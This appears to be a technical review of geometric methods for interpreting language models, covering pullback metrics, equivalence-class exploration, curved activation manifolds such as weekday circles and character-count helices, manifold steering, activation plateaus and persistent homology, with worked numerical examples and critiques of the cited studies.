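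1. Compute the Jacobian and the pullback metric at the current input vector.
2. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the metric.
3. Pick an eigenvector at random. SiMEC picks from those with eigenvalue zero and SiMExp from the rest.
4. Move a distance $\delta$ along it.

Both also push the vectors back into a range of coordinate values that the model's embedding layer could produce. A user can restrict the moves to chosen tokens or image patches.

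The published version sets the step length to

$$\delta = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest one that isn't zero, and $\eta$ is a multiplier of 1 or 10. The preliminary version, which Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, used $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$ for SiMEC and twice that for SiMExp. They reasoned that SiMEC has to follow a possibly curved class closely, while SiMExp is trying to leave the class anyway and can afford longer steps.

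The eigenvalue calculation takes most of the computing time. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, so doubling the coordinates makes it take about eight times as long. On one H100 graphics card, a step took about 0.3 seconds per token in the BERT experiments, or five minutes for 1,000 steps on a single token. Benfenati and colleagues plan to compute only some of the eigenvectors for larger models. For classifiers, ordinary linear algebra offers a shortcut, because the non-zero eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are the same as those of $JJ^\top$, which has only one row per output. With three labels, $JJ^\top$ is a 3-by-3 matrix, while $J^\top J$ is 768-by-768. Any direction at right angles to all the rows of $J$ is null. In the two-input example, $JJ^\top$ is the single number $0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125$.

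### When a step is too long

The two-input example also shows how much the step length matters. Under the preprint's rule, SiMEC moves a distance of $1/\sqrt{0.3125} \approx 1.79$ in the direction $(2, -1)$, from the origin to $(1.6, -0.8)$. At that point, $x + 2y$ is still 0 and the output is still 0.5.

SiMExp moves twice as far along $(1, 2)$, a distance of 3.58, and reaches $(1.6, 3.2)$. There, $x + 2y = 8$ and the output is about 0.9997. The actual change is 0.5, but the pullback metric predicts a change of $\sqrt{0.3125} \times 3.58 = 2$, which is impossible for a probability. The eigenvalue describes the slope at the origin, and the step goes well beyond the region where that slope applies.

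The problem is worse at the next step. The sigmoid is nearly flat at $(1.6, 3.2)$, so the non-zero eigenvalue drops to about 0.0000006, and the step under the preprint's rule is about 2,700 long. The published rule avoids this because, with only one non-zero eigenvalue, the ratio is 1 and the step length is $\eta$. A first step of length 1 takes the output to 0.90, a change of 0.40, compared with 0.56 predicted from the metric. A first step of length 10 takes the output almost to 1, a change of just under 0.5, compared with a predicted 5.6.

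Under the published rule, the step size does not depend on how steeply the output changes. If every entry of $J$ were 100 times larger, the ratio of the eigenvalues, and so the step, would stay the same. The rule also depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which is the hardest to tell apart from rounding error. If the true non-zero eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.003, the step is 0.1 for $\eta = 1$. If the computer also returns 0.000000003 for a direction that is really null, and the program counts it as non-zero, the step shrinks to 0.0001. Benfenati and colleagues mention that the calculation can produce negative eigenvalues, which an exact pullback metric never has.

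SiMEC worked well in the example because the class is a straight line. For $f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2$, the class of $(1, 0)$ is a circle, and the null direction at each point is the tangent. A step of 0.1 along the tangent leads to $(1, 0.1)$, where the output is 1.01 instead of 1. Each further step adds another 0.01, so the output reaches 1.10 after ten steps. Covering the same distance in 100 steps of 0.01 raises the output only to 1.01, but takes ten times as many eigenvalue calculations. The metric can't be used to detect this drift, because the change it predicts along a null direction is always zero.

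### Tests on images and text

Benfenati and colleagues tested the algorithms on two image datasets and two text datasets. They used vision transformers, which treat patches of an image much as BERT treats tokens, to classify handwritten digits in MNIST and objects such as cats and planes in CIFAR-10. For text, one BERT model labelled sentences from the Measuring-Hate-Speech dataset as neutral, offensive or hate speech, and another filled in masked words in WinoBias, a dataset about gender bias. Each run had 1,000 steps. In the main experiments, the algorithms could change every patch of an image but only one token in a text, the one with the highest attribution score, which measures a token's influence on the prediction.

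On average, SiMEC kept the probability of the original label almost constant, while SiMExp lowered it. Judging by the values marked on their plot, the average for the hate speech data stayed at 0.88 under SiMEC and fell to 0.44 under SiMExp. They also counted how often two labels swapped places in the model's ranking:

| Algorithm and multiplier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | WinoBias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
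| SiMEC, η = 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SiMEC, η = 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| SiMExp, η = 1 | 1.31 | 2.60* | 0.13 | 0.75* |
| SiMExp, η = 10 | 11.91* | 18.70* | 3.25* | 3.64* |

The numbers are average swaps per 1,000 steps, and an asterisk means that the top label changed at least once. With the smaller multiplier, SiMExp never changed the top label on MNIST or WinoBias. It may still have succeeded, since any change in the probabilities means, by definition, that the input has left its class. For the same reason, the swap count is a lenient test of SiMEC, as a label's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without a swap. The probability curves are better evidence that SiMEC works.

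The comparison method was too weak to show how much SiMEC gains from the eigenvectors. It moved the embedding along the gradient of the model's output, with a little random noise at right angles. The output changes fastest along the gradient, so this method was bound to do badly at keeping the output constant. Random directions would be a stronger baseline. When only two of 768 directions affect the output, a random step of length 1 typically has a combined component of about 0.05 in those two, so random steps would also stay close to the equivalence class for a short while.

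SiMExp covered a region with roughly ten times the volume of SiMEC's, estimated from the range of values along the main directions of variation. Benfenati and colleagues suspect that SiMExp had a preferred direction. The number of available directions could explain this. In a three-label classifier, SiMExp chooses between two directions at each step and can easily make steady progress, while SiMEC chooses among hundreds. If SiMEC's successive directions are unrelated, 1,000 steps take it only about 32 step lengths from the start (the square root of 1,000). SiMEC may therefore explore only a small part of the class, near the original input.

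### Turning vectors back into words

The vectors that SiMEC and SiMExp reach are almost never the embeddings of actual tokens. To get readable text, Benfenati and colleagues first limit each coordinate to a range derived from the embedding layer. They then pass the vectors through a BERT trained to fill in masked words, which returns a token for each position. For a sentence classifier, they use a BERT with the same number of layers and the same embedding size as the classifier. The decoded tokens replace the original ones only at the positions that the algorithm changed.

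The decoded text may not give the same output, because decoding can move the input out of its class. Suppose that SiMEC has reached $(1.6, -0.8)$ in the two-input example, with output 0.5, and that the nearest vocabulary entry is $(1.5, -0.5)$. Replacing the vector with that entry changes the output to 0.62. The masked-word model may not pick the nearest entry, since it is trained to choose words that fit the sentence. The permitted range is also wider than the region that real embeddings occupy, as Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge, so the vector may be off-distribution before decoding starts.

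In one example, the model labels a crude insult offensive. After 760 steps of SiMEC, the decoded text was identical to the original. After 760 steps of SiMExp, a full stop had replaced "mother" and "die" had replaced the second half of "swine", and the model labelled the result hate speech. No one would write that sentence, so we can't learn much from the new label about how the model treats real insults. The plot marks the embedding vector as hate speech at step 400 and as neutral at step 640, but the label of the decoded text didn't change until step 750.

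The paper measures how well decoding preserves the output by the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities for the vector and for the decoded input. This is the smallest amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by how far it moves. The median was 0.0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. If all labels count as equally far apart, 0.049 means moving 4.9 percentage points. The main text gives no simple percentage for how often decoding preserves the output. When SiMExp's decoded input at first received a different label from its vector, the two labels later agreed in only 10.9 per cent of cases, after 291 steps on average.

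SiMEC's median of 0.0 is less impressive than it looks, because text that decodes back to the original gets the same probabilities, as in the example of the insult. SiMEC's decoded inputs changed about 37 times less from one step to the next than SiMExp's, so many of them may have been copies of the original. The figures also seem to combine text with images, which are easier to decode because the vision transformers' embedding layer can run in reverse. A better measure would be the share of decoded texts that differ from the original and still get the same probabilities.

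In the preprint, Benfenati and colleagues also took the five most likely tokens for each explored position in eight sentences and classified the resulting texts. Some texts decoded from SiMEC's vectors received a different label, so a vector inside the class can decode to a text outside it.

### Eigenvalues as a measure of importance

The preprint also uses the pullback metric to rank tokens. It computes the metric separately for each token's embedding and takes the largest eigenvalue as the token's importance, since a large eigenvalue means that some small change to that embedding would change the output a lot. In a sentence that the model labelled offensive, the start marker, "politicians", "corrupt" and a fragment of "deceitful" ranked highest. When another model filled a gap with "ham", the most important tokens were "pizza" and "cheese".

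Benfenati and colleagues tested the ranking against words that human annotators had marked as reasons for their labels in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. The cosine similarity between the model's scores and the annotators' averaged 0.707 for the team's method, 0.700 for an established method called Relevancy, and 0.583 for Attention Rollout, which adds up attention across layers. The team claims this proves its method more effective, but the similarities varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.3. If the averages come from the 1,924 test sentences, each has a standard error of about 0.007, as large as the lead over Relevancy. The published paper's main text omits the comparison.

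Agreement with annotators also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because the model may rely on different words than people do. The eigenvalue also depends on how we measure the output. In the two-input example, it falls from 0.3125 at the origin to nearly zero at $(1.6, 3.2)$, where the model gives one answer a probability close to 1. A token can therefore look unimportant only because the probability is already so high, even if that token is what raised it. If we measure the output in log odds instead, which here are $x + 2y$, the eigenvalue is 5 everywhere. The null direction is the same under both measures.

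### A metric from a separate encoder

Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, also derive a metric from a Jacobian, but they use the Jacobian of a small separate neural network, an encoder, instead of BERT's. They train the encoder to compress BERT's layer 9 embeddings from 768 numbers to 64 so that a simple formula can approximately reconstruct the originals. They then ask whether the encoder's Jacobian at each token helps to classify sentences.

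For each token, they compute $JJ^\top$, a 64-by-64 matrix, add a small constant to its diagonal and invert it. They average a sentence's matrices using the Fréchet mean, the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all of them, under a distance suited to such matrices. For 1-by-1 matrices, which are just positive numbers, this is the geometric mean, so 1 and 100 average to 10 rather than 50.5. After a transformation that flattens the curved space of matrices, a logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, predicts the sentence's label from the averaged matrix's 2,080 distinct entries.

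Three datasets served as the main test. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, CREAK whether a common-sense claim is true, and RTE whether one text follows from another. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance level:

| Features | CoLA | CREAK | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BERT's embeddings | 0.731 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Average of the trained encoder's outputs | 0.754 | 0.664 | 0.630 |
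| Metric from a random encoder | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
| Metric from the trained encoder | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| Metric features, with the first row's classifier | 0.740 | 0.615 | 0.592 |

The metric from the trained encoder did best on all three datasets. Because a random encoder also beat the plain average, Konior and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the geometric averaging rather than to anything the encoder learned. In the table, the random encoder accounts for 54 to 59 per cent of the gain. But averaging the trained encoder's outputs without any metric accounts for almost half of the gain on CoLA and CREAK and nearly all of it on RTE. A simpler random map, with one linear layer followed by a non-linear function, did worse than the plain average on all three, so geometric averaging alone is not enough.

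The last row casts more doubt on the result. The classifier for the plain average rescales each feature to a common spread, but the classifier for the metric does not. When Konior and colleagues used the rescaling classifier for both, the metric's lead shrank to 0.009 on CoLA and 0.001 on RTE, and the metric fell behind by 0.031 on CREAK. They use this comparison to argue that the larger number of features doesn't explain the gain. The comparison also suggests that much of the gain depends on how the classifier scales the features.

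They included a fourth dataset, FEVER-Symmetric, as a control because the wording of its claims should not reveal their labels. The metric scored 0.507, close to chance as intended, but the plain average scored 0.425. Most of the claims have a near-identical twin with the opposite label. When one twin is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier tends to give the second the label of the first, which is wrong. This also affected the metric, which scored 0.445 on the claims that have a twin.

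Konior and colleagues acknowledge that the name "pullback metric" is an abuse of language. The strict pullback would be the 768-by-768 matrix $J^\top J$, which has at least 704 null directions because the encoder has only 64 outputs. Their 64-by-64 matrix describes how the encoder stretches and squeezes the space around a token. With a random encoder, this matrix is a complicated function of the token's position, but it can still help a classifier because the position carries information. They also tried limiting the metric to 16 directions estimated to follow the data. On CoLA, this gave an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.784 for 16 random directions.

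The metric doesn't depend on BERT's output or any layer after the ninth, so it can't show which changes leave BERT's output unchanged. Those changes may be quite different from the ones that leave the encoder's output unchanged. For example, suppose the model is $\sigma(x + 2y)$ and the encoder returns only $x$. The encoder's null direction is $(0, 1)$, but moving from the origin to $(0, 1)$ raises the model's output from 0.5 to 0.88.

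## Moving a model's internal activations along curves

Benfenati and colleagues start from a classifier's output and look for moves that leave it unchanged. Other researchers start from the activations of generative models, which predict the next token from the text so far, as today's chatbots do. They find a curve along which a known quantity changes, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line, then move an activation along it and check whether the output changes to match.

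### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. One group gave the circle of days, and another gave a circle of months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century.

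The two coordinates of a circle might be two separate features. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so a model could store them as two unrelated numbers. Engels and colleagues tested for this by rotating the plane and estimating how much one coordinate reveals about the other. For the weekdays, the coordinates were more informative about each other at every angle than in typical groups.

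The circles suit modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, four days after Friday is 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the answer is Tuesday. On a circle, adding four days is a rotation by four sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues report, based on interventions, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer such questions about days and months. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes these interventions as removing the existing representation and writing the circle in directly. Engels and colleagues conclude that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks, but later work disputes this conclusion.

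### Counting the characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts when the next word no longer fits. A person can see the margin, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

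In the main example, a line can hold 50 characters and has 42 so far. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to break the line first. To decide, the model needs the current count, the line width and the length of the next word.

The team first looked for a single direction along which the count increases. Linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), but the activations could still lie on a curve. Points on a corkscrew, for example, advance steadily along its axis, so a regression would recover the axis but not the turns.

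They made more progress with a learned dictionary of 10 million features, which serves a similar purpose to the sparse autoencoders. Two features were active on the last word of the example, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for 45 to 65. When the team averaged each feature's activity by character count, they found ten features with smooth, overlapping ranges, which suggested that the features were pieces of one continuous curve. To draw the curve, they averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with the same count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The curve is one-dimensional, since the count alone determines the position on it, but it twists through six dimensions and looks like a helix in the first three.

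These are averages, and individual activations scatter around them. Classifiers trained to predict the count from the activations after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters. The curve's ripples are also not specific to counting. Gurnee and colleagues show that similar ripples appear whenever many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the analysis on models with public weights and finds features with similar hill-shaped ranges. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often omitted their role in counting, which shows a risk of relying on a language model to label parts of an embedding space.

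### Why a curve works better than a line

A curve that winds through several dimensions can store 150 counts as vectors that have similar lengths and are still well separated. A straight line would be a poor way to store them. If neighbouring counts are a distance $\delta$ apart on a line, the first and last are $149\delta$ apart, so either some vectors become very long or neighbouring counts become hard to tell apart. Normalization inside the network would also remove most of the differences in length.

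The curve also makes the count easier to compare with the line width, which the model represents on a second curve, found on the line-break tokens. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying each vector by a matrix and taking the dot product, the sum in the numerator of the cosine formula. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would give 2,250 on a 50-character line, where the end is near, and 4,500 on a 100-character line, where it isn't.

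The comparison works if the vectors lie on a circle. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the vector for a count of $i$ points at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and the vector for a width of $k$ points at $2k$ degrees. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when the count equals the width. If the head first adds 10 degrees to the angle of each count vector, the dot product peaks five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width.

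Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar. They trained a separate direction to detect each count and each width. In the model's activations, a count's direction is most similar to a width's when the two values are equal, but the cosine reaches only about 0.25. After the head's matrices multiply these directions, the cosine is close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

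A single head of this kind gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the model has several heads with different offsets, and their combined output is different for each of these distances. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

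### Changing the count

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations along the curve's main directions in one early layer. For comparison, they did the same with the same number of random directions. Removing the curve's main directions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

They also changed the count in the aluminum example. For each new count $c$, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for $c$:

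$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens, setting the second-to-last token's count six lower to keep the two consistent. If $c$ is 30, for instance, there is plenty of room for "aluminum". Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap worked for the number of characters left.

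Averages such as $\mu_{120}$ may carry information about the line width as well as the count, because a count of 120 occurs only in lines at least 120 characters wide. This problem may be small, because the team found the line width mainly on the line-break tokens, which the swap doesn't change.

Another of their tests changes the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in git diffs, a format for listing changes to code, they attend to the characters "@@", where it can make sense to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. This disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. They then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from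 the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more. Although few people would write such text, the test is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the mechanism predicts a mistake that the model makes with unedited activations.

Results from another model are less clear. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that removing a similar helix from layer 5 had little effect on line breaks within the normal range of line widths, but the error grew as lines became wider. The model may have some other way to handle shorter lines. The paper also trained adapters to arrange the activations in a prescribed shape. An idealized helix gave an average line-break error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced straight line, so the curve helped, but training directly on the task gave a lower error of 4.6.

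### Cutting across the circle

The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the activations lie on a circle, a straight line between two of them passes through the inside. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, and 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday. If all texts produce activations near the circle, the later layers have had no training on anything like this point.

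Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four months after January?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in their known order. They then compared two routes from one average to another, moving an activation in small steps either along the curve or in a straight line.

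Along the curve, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the possible answers.

To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions without any intervention, and calculated how far each steered output $p$ was from the nearest distribution $q$ on that curve:

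$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The distance is 0 between identical distributions. It is 0.22 between a distribution that gives two answers probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent and one that gives them 20 and 80 per cent.

They also took a path along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, which amounts to using a pullback metric. The last two columns show how closely the resulting activation path and a straight line each followed the curve fitted to the activations.

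| Task | Output distance, along the curve | Output distance, straight line | $R^2$ of the path found from outputs | $R^2$ of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Moving along the curve reduced the output distance, totalled over the whole path, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The backward search supports the same conclusion, although it covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions in which the team fitted the curve.

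This comparison doesn't show that the smooth curve itself matters. The curved path from Monday to Thursday goes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model gives those answers on the way. A path of short straight segments from each day to the next would do the same. In the circle example, the midpoint of such a segment is still 0.90 from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues would need to include this path to separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of passing through each day's average.

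Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a quantity with more intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one approached the same distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, changing the mean of the input numbers from 300 to 700 moved the activations along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line between the ends of this curve shifted the mean of the predictions to 500 on the way, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along the curve kept their standard deviation close to 100.

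However, the model also produces widely spread predictions on its own. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predictions spread out, then narrowed again over about 300 numbers. A wide distribution is still wrong for someone who wants a standard deviation of 100, but whether it counts as off-distribution depends on which texts the researcher included when drawing the curve.

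In *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), a curved method also beat a linear one based on PCA, particularly where distances along the data differed most from straight-line distances. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its formula, rather than measures, that the model's abilities degrade as steering pushes an activation farther from its usual region.

### Plateaus between the days

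If the circle represents the week continuously, small steps along it should change the model's behaviour gradually. Earlier work gives reason to doubt this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved the activation after the first layer from its value for one text towards its value for another. The output hardly changed at first, then changed quickly at a boundary, and the path between two texts usually crossed only one boundary. Models with random weights had none of these stable regions, where the output hardly changes, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

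Later work calls these regions activation plateaus. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, so that changes in length don't confound the results. Rotating $(5, 0)$ by 37 degrees towards $(0, 1)$ gives about $(4, 3)$, which still has length 5, while adding 3 to the second coordinate would give a length of 5.83. The paper edits the activation in layer 2 and measures the effect in the second-to-last layer, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie in between.

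When a small push has no effect, the activation may not have reached the boundary of its plateau, so a larger push in the same direction could still change the model's output.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for plateaus on the weekday circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the curve as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but moved the weekday token's activation in layer 2 rather than steering in layer 28. The model's behaviour now changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They also computed the overall size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28, which measures how strongly the later activation responds to a small change in the earlier one. It had seven minima, one at each day, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

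Steering in layer 28 gave a smoother change, as in the earlier study. Because very few layers follow it, a change in the activation translates almost directly into a change in the output probabilities. Gradual behaviour in this layer therefore doesn't show that the model represents the week as continuous.

Gupta and colleagues also searched for texts whose activations fall between the days. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday towards its neighbour, as if the circle also represented the time of day. Explicit clock times did cause such shifts, but only of up to 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. When the model had to predict the hour a train leaves, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the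 prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation at the full stop still lay along the spoke of one of the two days, not between spokes. It moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. This complicates the argument against straight lines, because some ordinary sentences do produce activations inside the circle.

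Finally, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web excerpts ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and seven clusters remained.

These results make a continuous representation of the week unlikely in the models tested, but the evidence from sensitivity is weaker than the evidence from texts. Part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, though a smaller pattern remained without them. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces.

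The character-count curve could well be different. Weekdays have only seven values, with nothing in between, while Gurnee and colleagues had averages for 150 neighbouring counts, so close together that the model confuses counts several characters apart. Measuring sensitivity along that curve would show whether it has plateaus too.

### Effects through an unused pathway

A successful intervention shows that editing part of an activation is enough to change the output, but not that the model normally uses that part to produce its answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises this problem for subspace patching, which replaces the part of an activation that lies in chosen directions with the corresponding part of an activation from another text.

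A two-number activation $(a, b)$ shows how patching can mislead. Suppose $a$ is 1 for texts about Monday and −1 for texts about Thursday, but no later layer uses it. Suppose $b$ is 0 for all these texts, although the later layers would make the model answer "Monday" if $b$ were 1. We take the activation of a Thursday text, $(-1, 0)$, and replace its component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ with that of a Monday text, $(1, 0)$. The result is $(0, 1)$, and the answer changes to "Monday". The edit worked by setting $b$ to a value that none of these texts produces, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the diagonal direction stores the day. Replacing the whole activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the answer unchanged.

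The same illusion can occur in subspaces with more dimensions, including the six-dimensional one that contains the character-count curve. But Gurnee and colleagues chose those six dimensions using PCA on average activations, which offers some protection. In the example, $b$ doesn't vary between texts, so PCA would pick the $a$ direction, and patching along it would have no effect. A search for the direction that changes the answer most would be more likely to find the diagonal.

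Other features could still share the six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this general risk but consider it smaller here, because the count is active on so many tokens that it leaves little room for other features. The attention heads and the "@@" experiment are a stronger answer to this concern, because both involve the model's behavior without edits to its activations.

Sutter and colleagues raised a related objection, pointing out that analyses with arbitrarily complex units of representation allow degenerate solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues respond by fitting the curve to activations that the model produces naturally, which rules out some of these solutions. For the weekdays, though, the data determine only seven points on the curve, and the fitting method determines the rest.

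Even if a circle passes through natural activations, the model may not use it to do the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026) argues that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by adding in base 10, and Gupta and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model can have a circle without computing with it. The model might do the addition elsewhere and use the circle only to hold the answer. In that case, moving the activation to a different day on the circle would still change the output.

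## Counting holes in the cloud of embeddings

Engels and colleagues recognized their circles because the days and months appeared on them in calendar order. Persistent homology can be used to search for loops without knowing such an order. It requires only the distances between points, and it records the distances at which clusters, loops and cavities appear and vanish. It covers every distance threshold, whereas the loops in a mapper graph depend on the chosen intervals and clustering settings.

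### From distances to lifetimes

The method has four steps.

1. Set the distance threshold to zero, so that every point stands alone.
2. Raise the threshold, and join any two points whose distance is no greater than it.
3. Fill in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to each other.
4. Record the threshold at which a loop of edges first surrounds a gap (its birth) and the threshold at which filled triangles cover the gap (its death).

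Researchers draw each loop as a bar from birth to death and call the set of bars a barcode. Clusters have bars too. Each point starts as its own cluster, and one bar ends whenever two clusters merge. A cavity, like the inside of a ball, appears when triangles enclose a space and vanishes when tetrahedra fill it.

The four corners of a unit square form a loop at a threshold of 1, when the four sides appear. At 1.41, the diagonals appear, every triangle fills in and the loop vanishes, so it lasts 0.41. For twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at 0.52, the distance between neighbours. As the threshold rises, triangles fill in along the rim, but the middle stays open until 1.73, when edges join every fourth point and the resulting triangles cover the centre. This loop lasts 1.21.

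Long-lived loops are harder to produce by accident. If no point moves by more than $\varepsilon$, no distance changes by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the birth and death of a loop each shift by at most $2\varepsilon$. Some point must therefore move by at least 0.10 to erase the square's loop, and by at least 0.30 to erase the circle's. *Modeling of Persistent Homology* (2017) describes the usual practice of treating the most prominent features as real and the rest as noise.

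A long lifetime protects less against missing data. Adding one point at the centre of the square removes its loop, and adding one at the centre of the circle makes the loop vanish at 1 instead of 1.73.

### Perforation in "Hidden Holes"

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, used persistent homology to compare transformers with LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time. Each sentence forms its own cloud, with one point per token. They summarize its holes in a number called perforation:

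$$\phi = H_1\log 2 + H_2\log 3 + H_3\log 5 + \dots$$

Here $H_1$ is the number of loops, $H_2$ the number of cavities, and so on. The weights are the logarithms of successive primes. The surface of a doughnut has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, and one cavity, so its perforation is $2\log 2 + \log 3 = \log 12$, or about 2.48. Since 12 factors into primes only as $2 \times 2 \times 3$, the perforation determines the number of holes of each kind.

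The formula does not use lifetimes. The square and the circle both have a perforation of $\log 2$, although the circle's loop lasts about three times as long.

Fitz and colleagues trained LSTMs on English, German and Japanese, and sampled 2,000 sentences at each stage of training. For transformers, they used saved checkpoints of Pythia. They also trained convolutional models, in which each layer combines only nearby tokens.

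| Model and layer | Perforation early in training | Perforation later |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, input embeddings | Usually mid-teens | Near 0 |
| LSTM, hidden states | Near 0 | Mid-teens |
| LSTM trained on random words, hidden states | About 2 | Near 0 |
| Convolutional model, middle layers | Slightly lower than later | 3 to 6 |
| Pythia 70M, all six layers | Drops sharply | Below 2 |

A value below 2 means an average sentence has at most two loops, so the trained transformer's embeddings have very few holes, and fewer than before training.

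The random words came from two artificial corpora with natural sentence lengths. One kept the word frequencies of real text and the other used all words equally often. Because the LSTMs developed holes only when trained on real languages, Fitz and colleagues suggest that perforation could help detect natural language. They conclude that it can't do so in transformers, but they changed the training data only for the LSTMs. The Pythia models were trained on ordinary text and received random words only as input.

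They attribute the transformers' lack of holes to their fully connected layers. This is possible, but the models also differ in size, training data and how they split text into tokens. Rogue coordinates could contribute too. If we give the corners of the square a third coordinate of 0, 10, 20 and 30, in order around the square, the points lie roughly along a line and no loop ever forms. The comparison is worth repeating with standardized embeddings.

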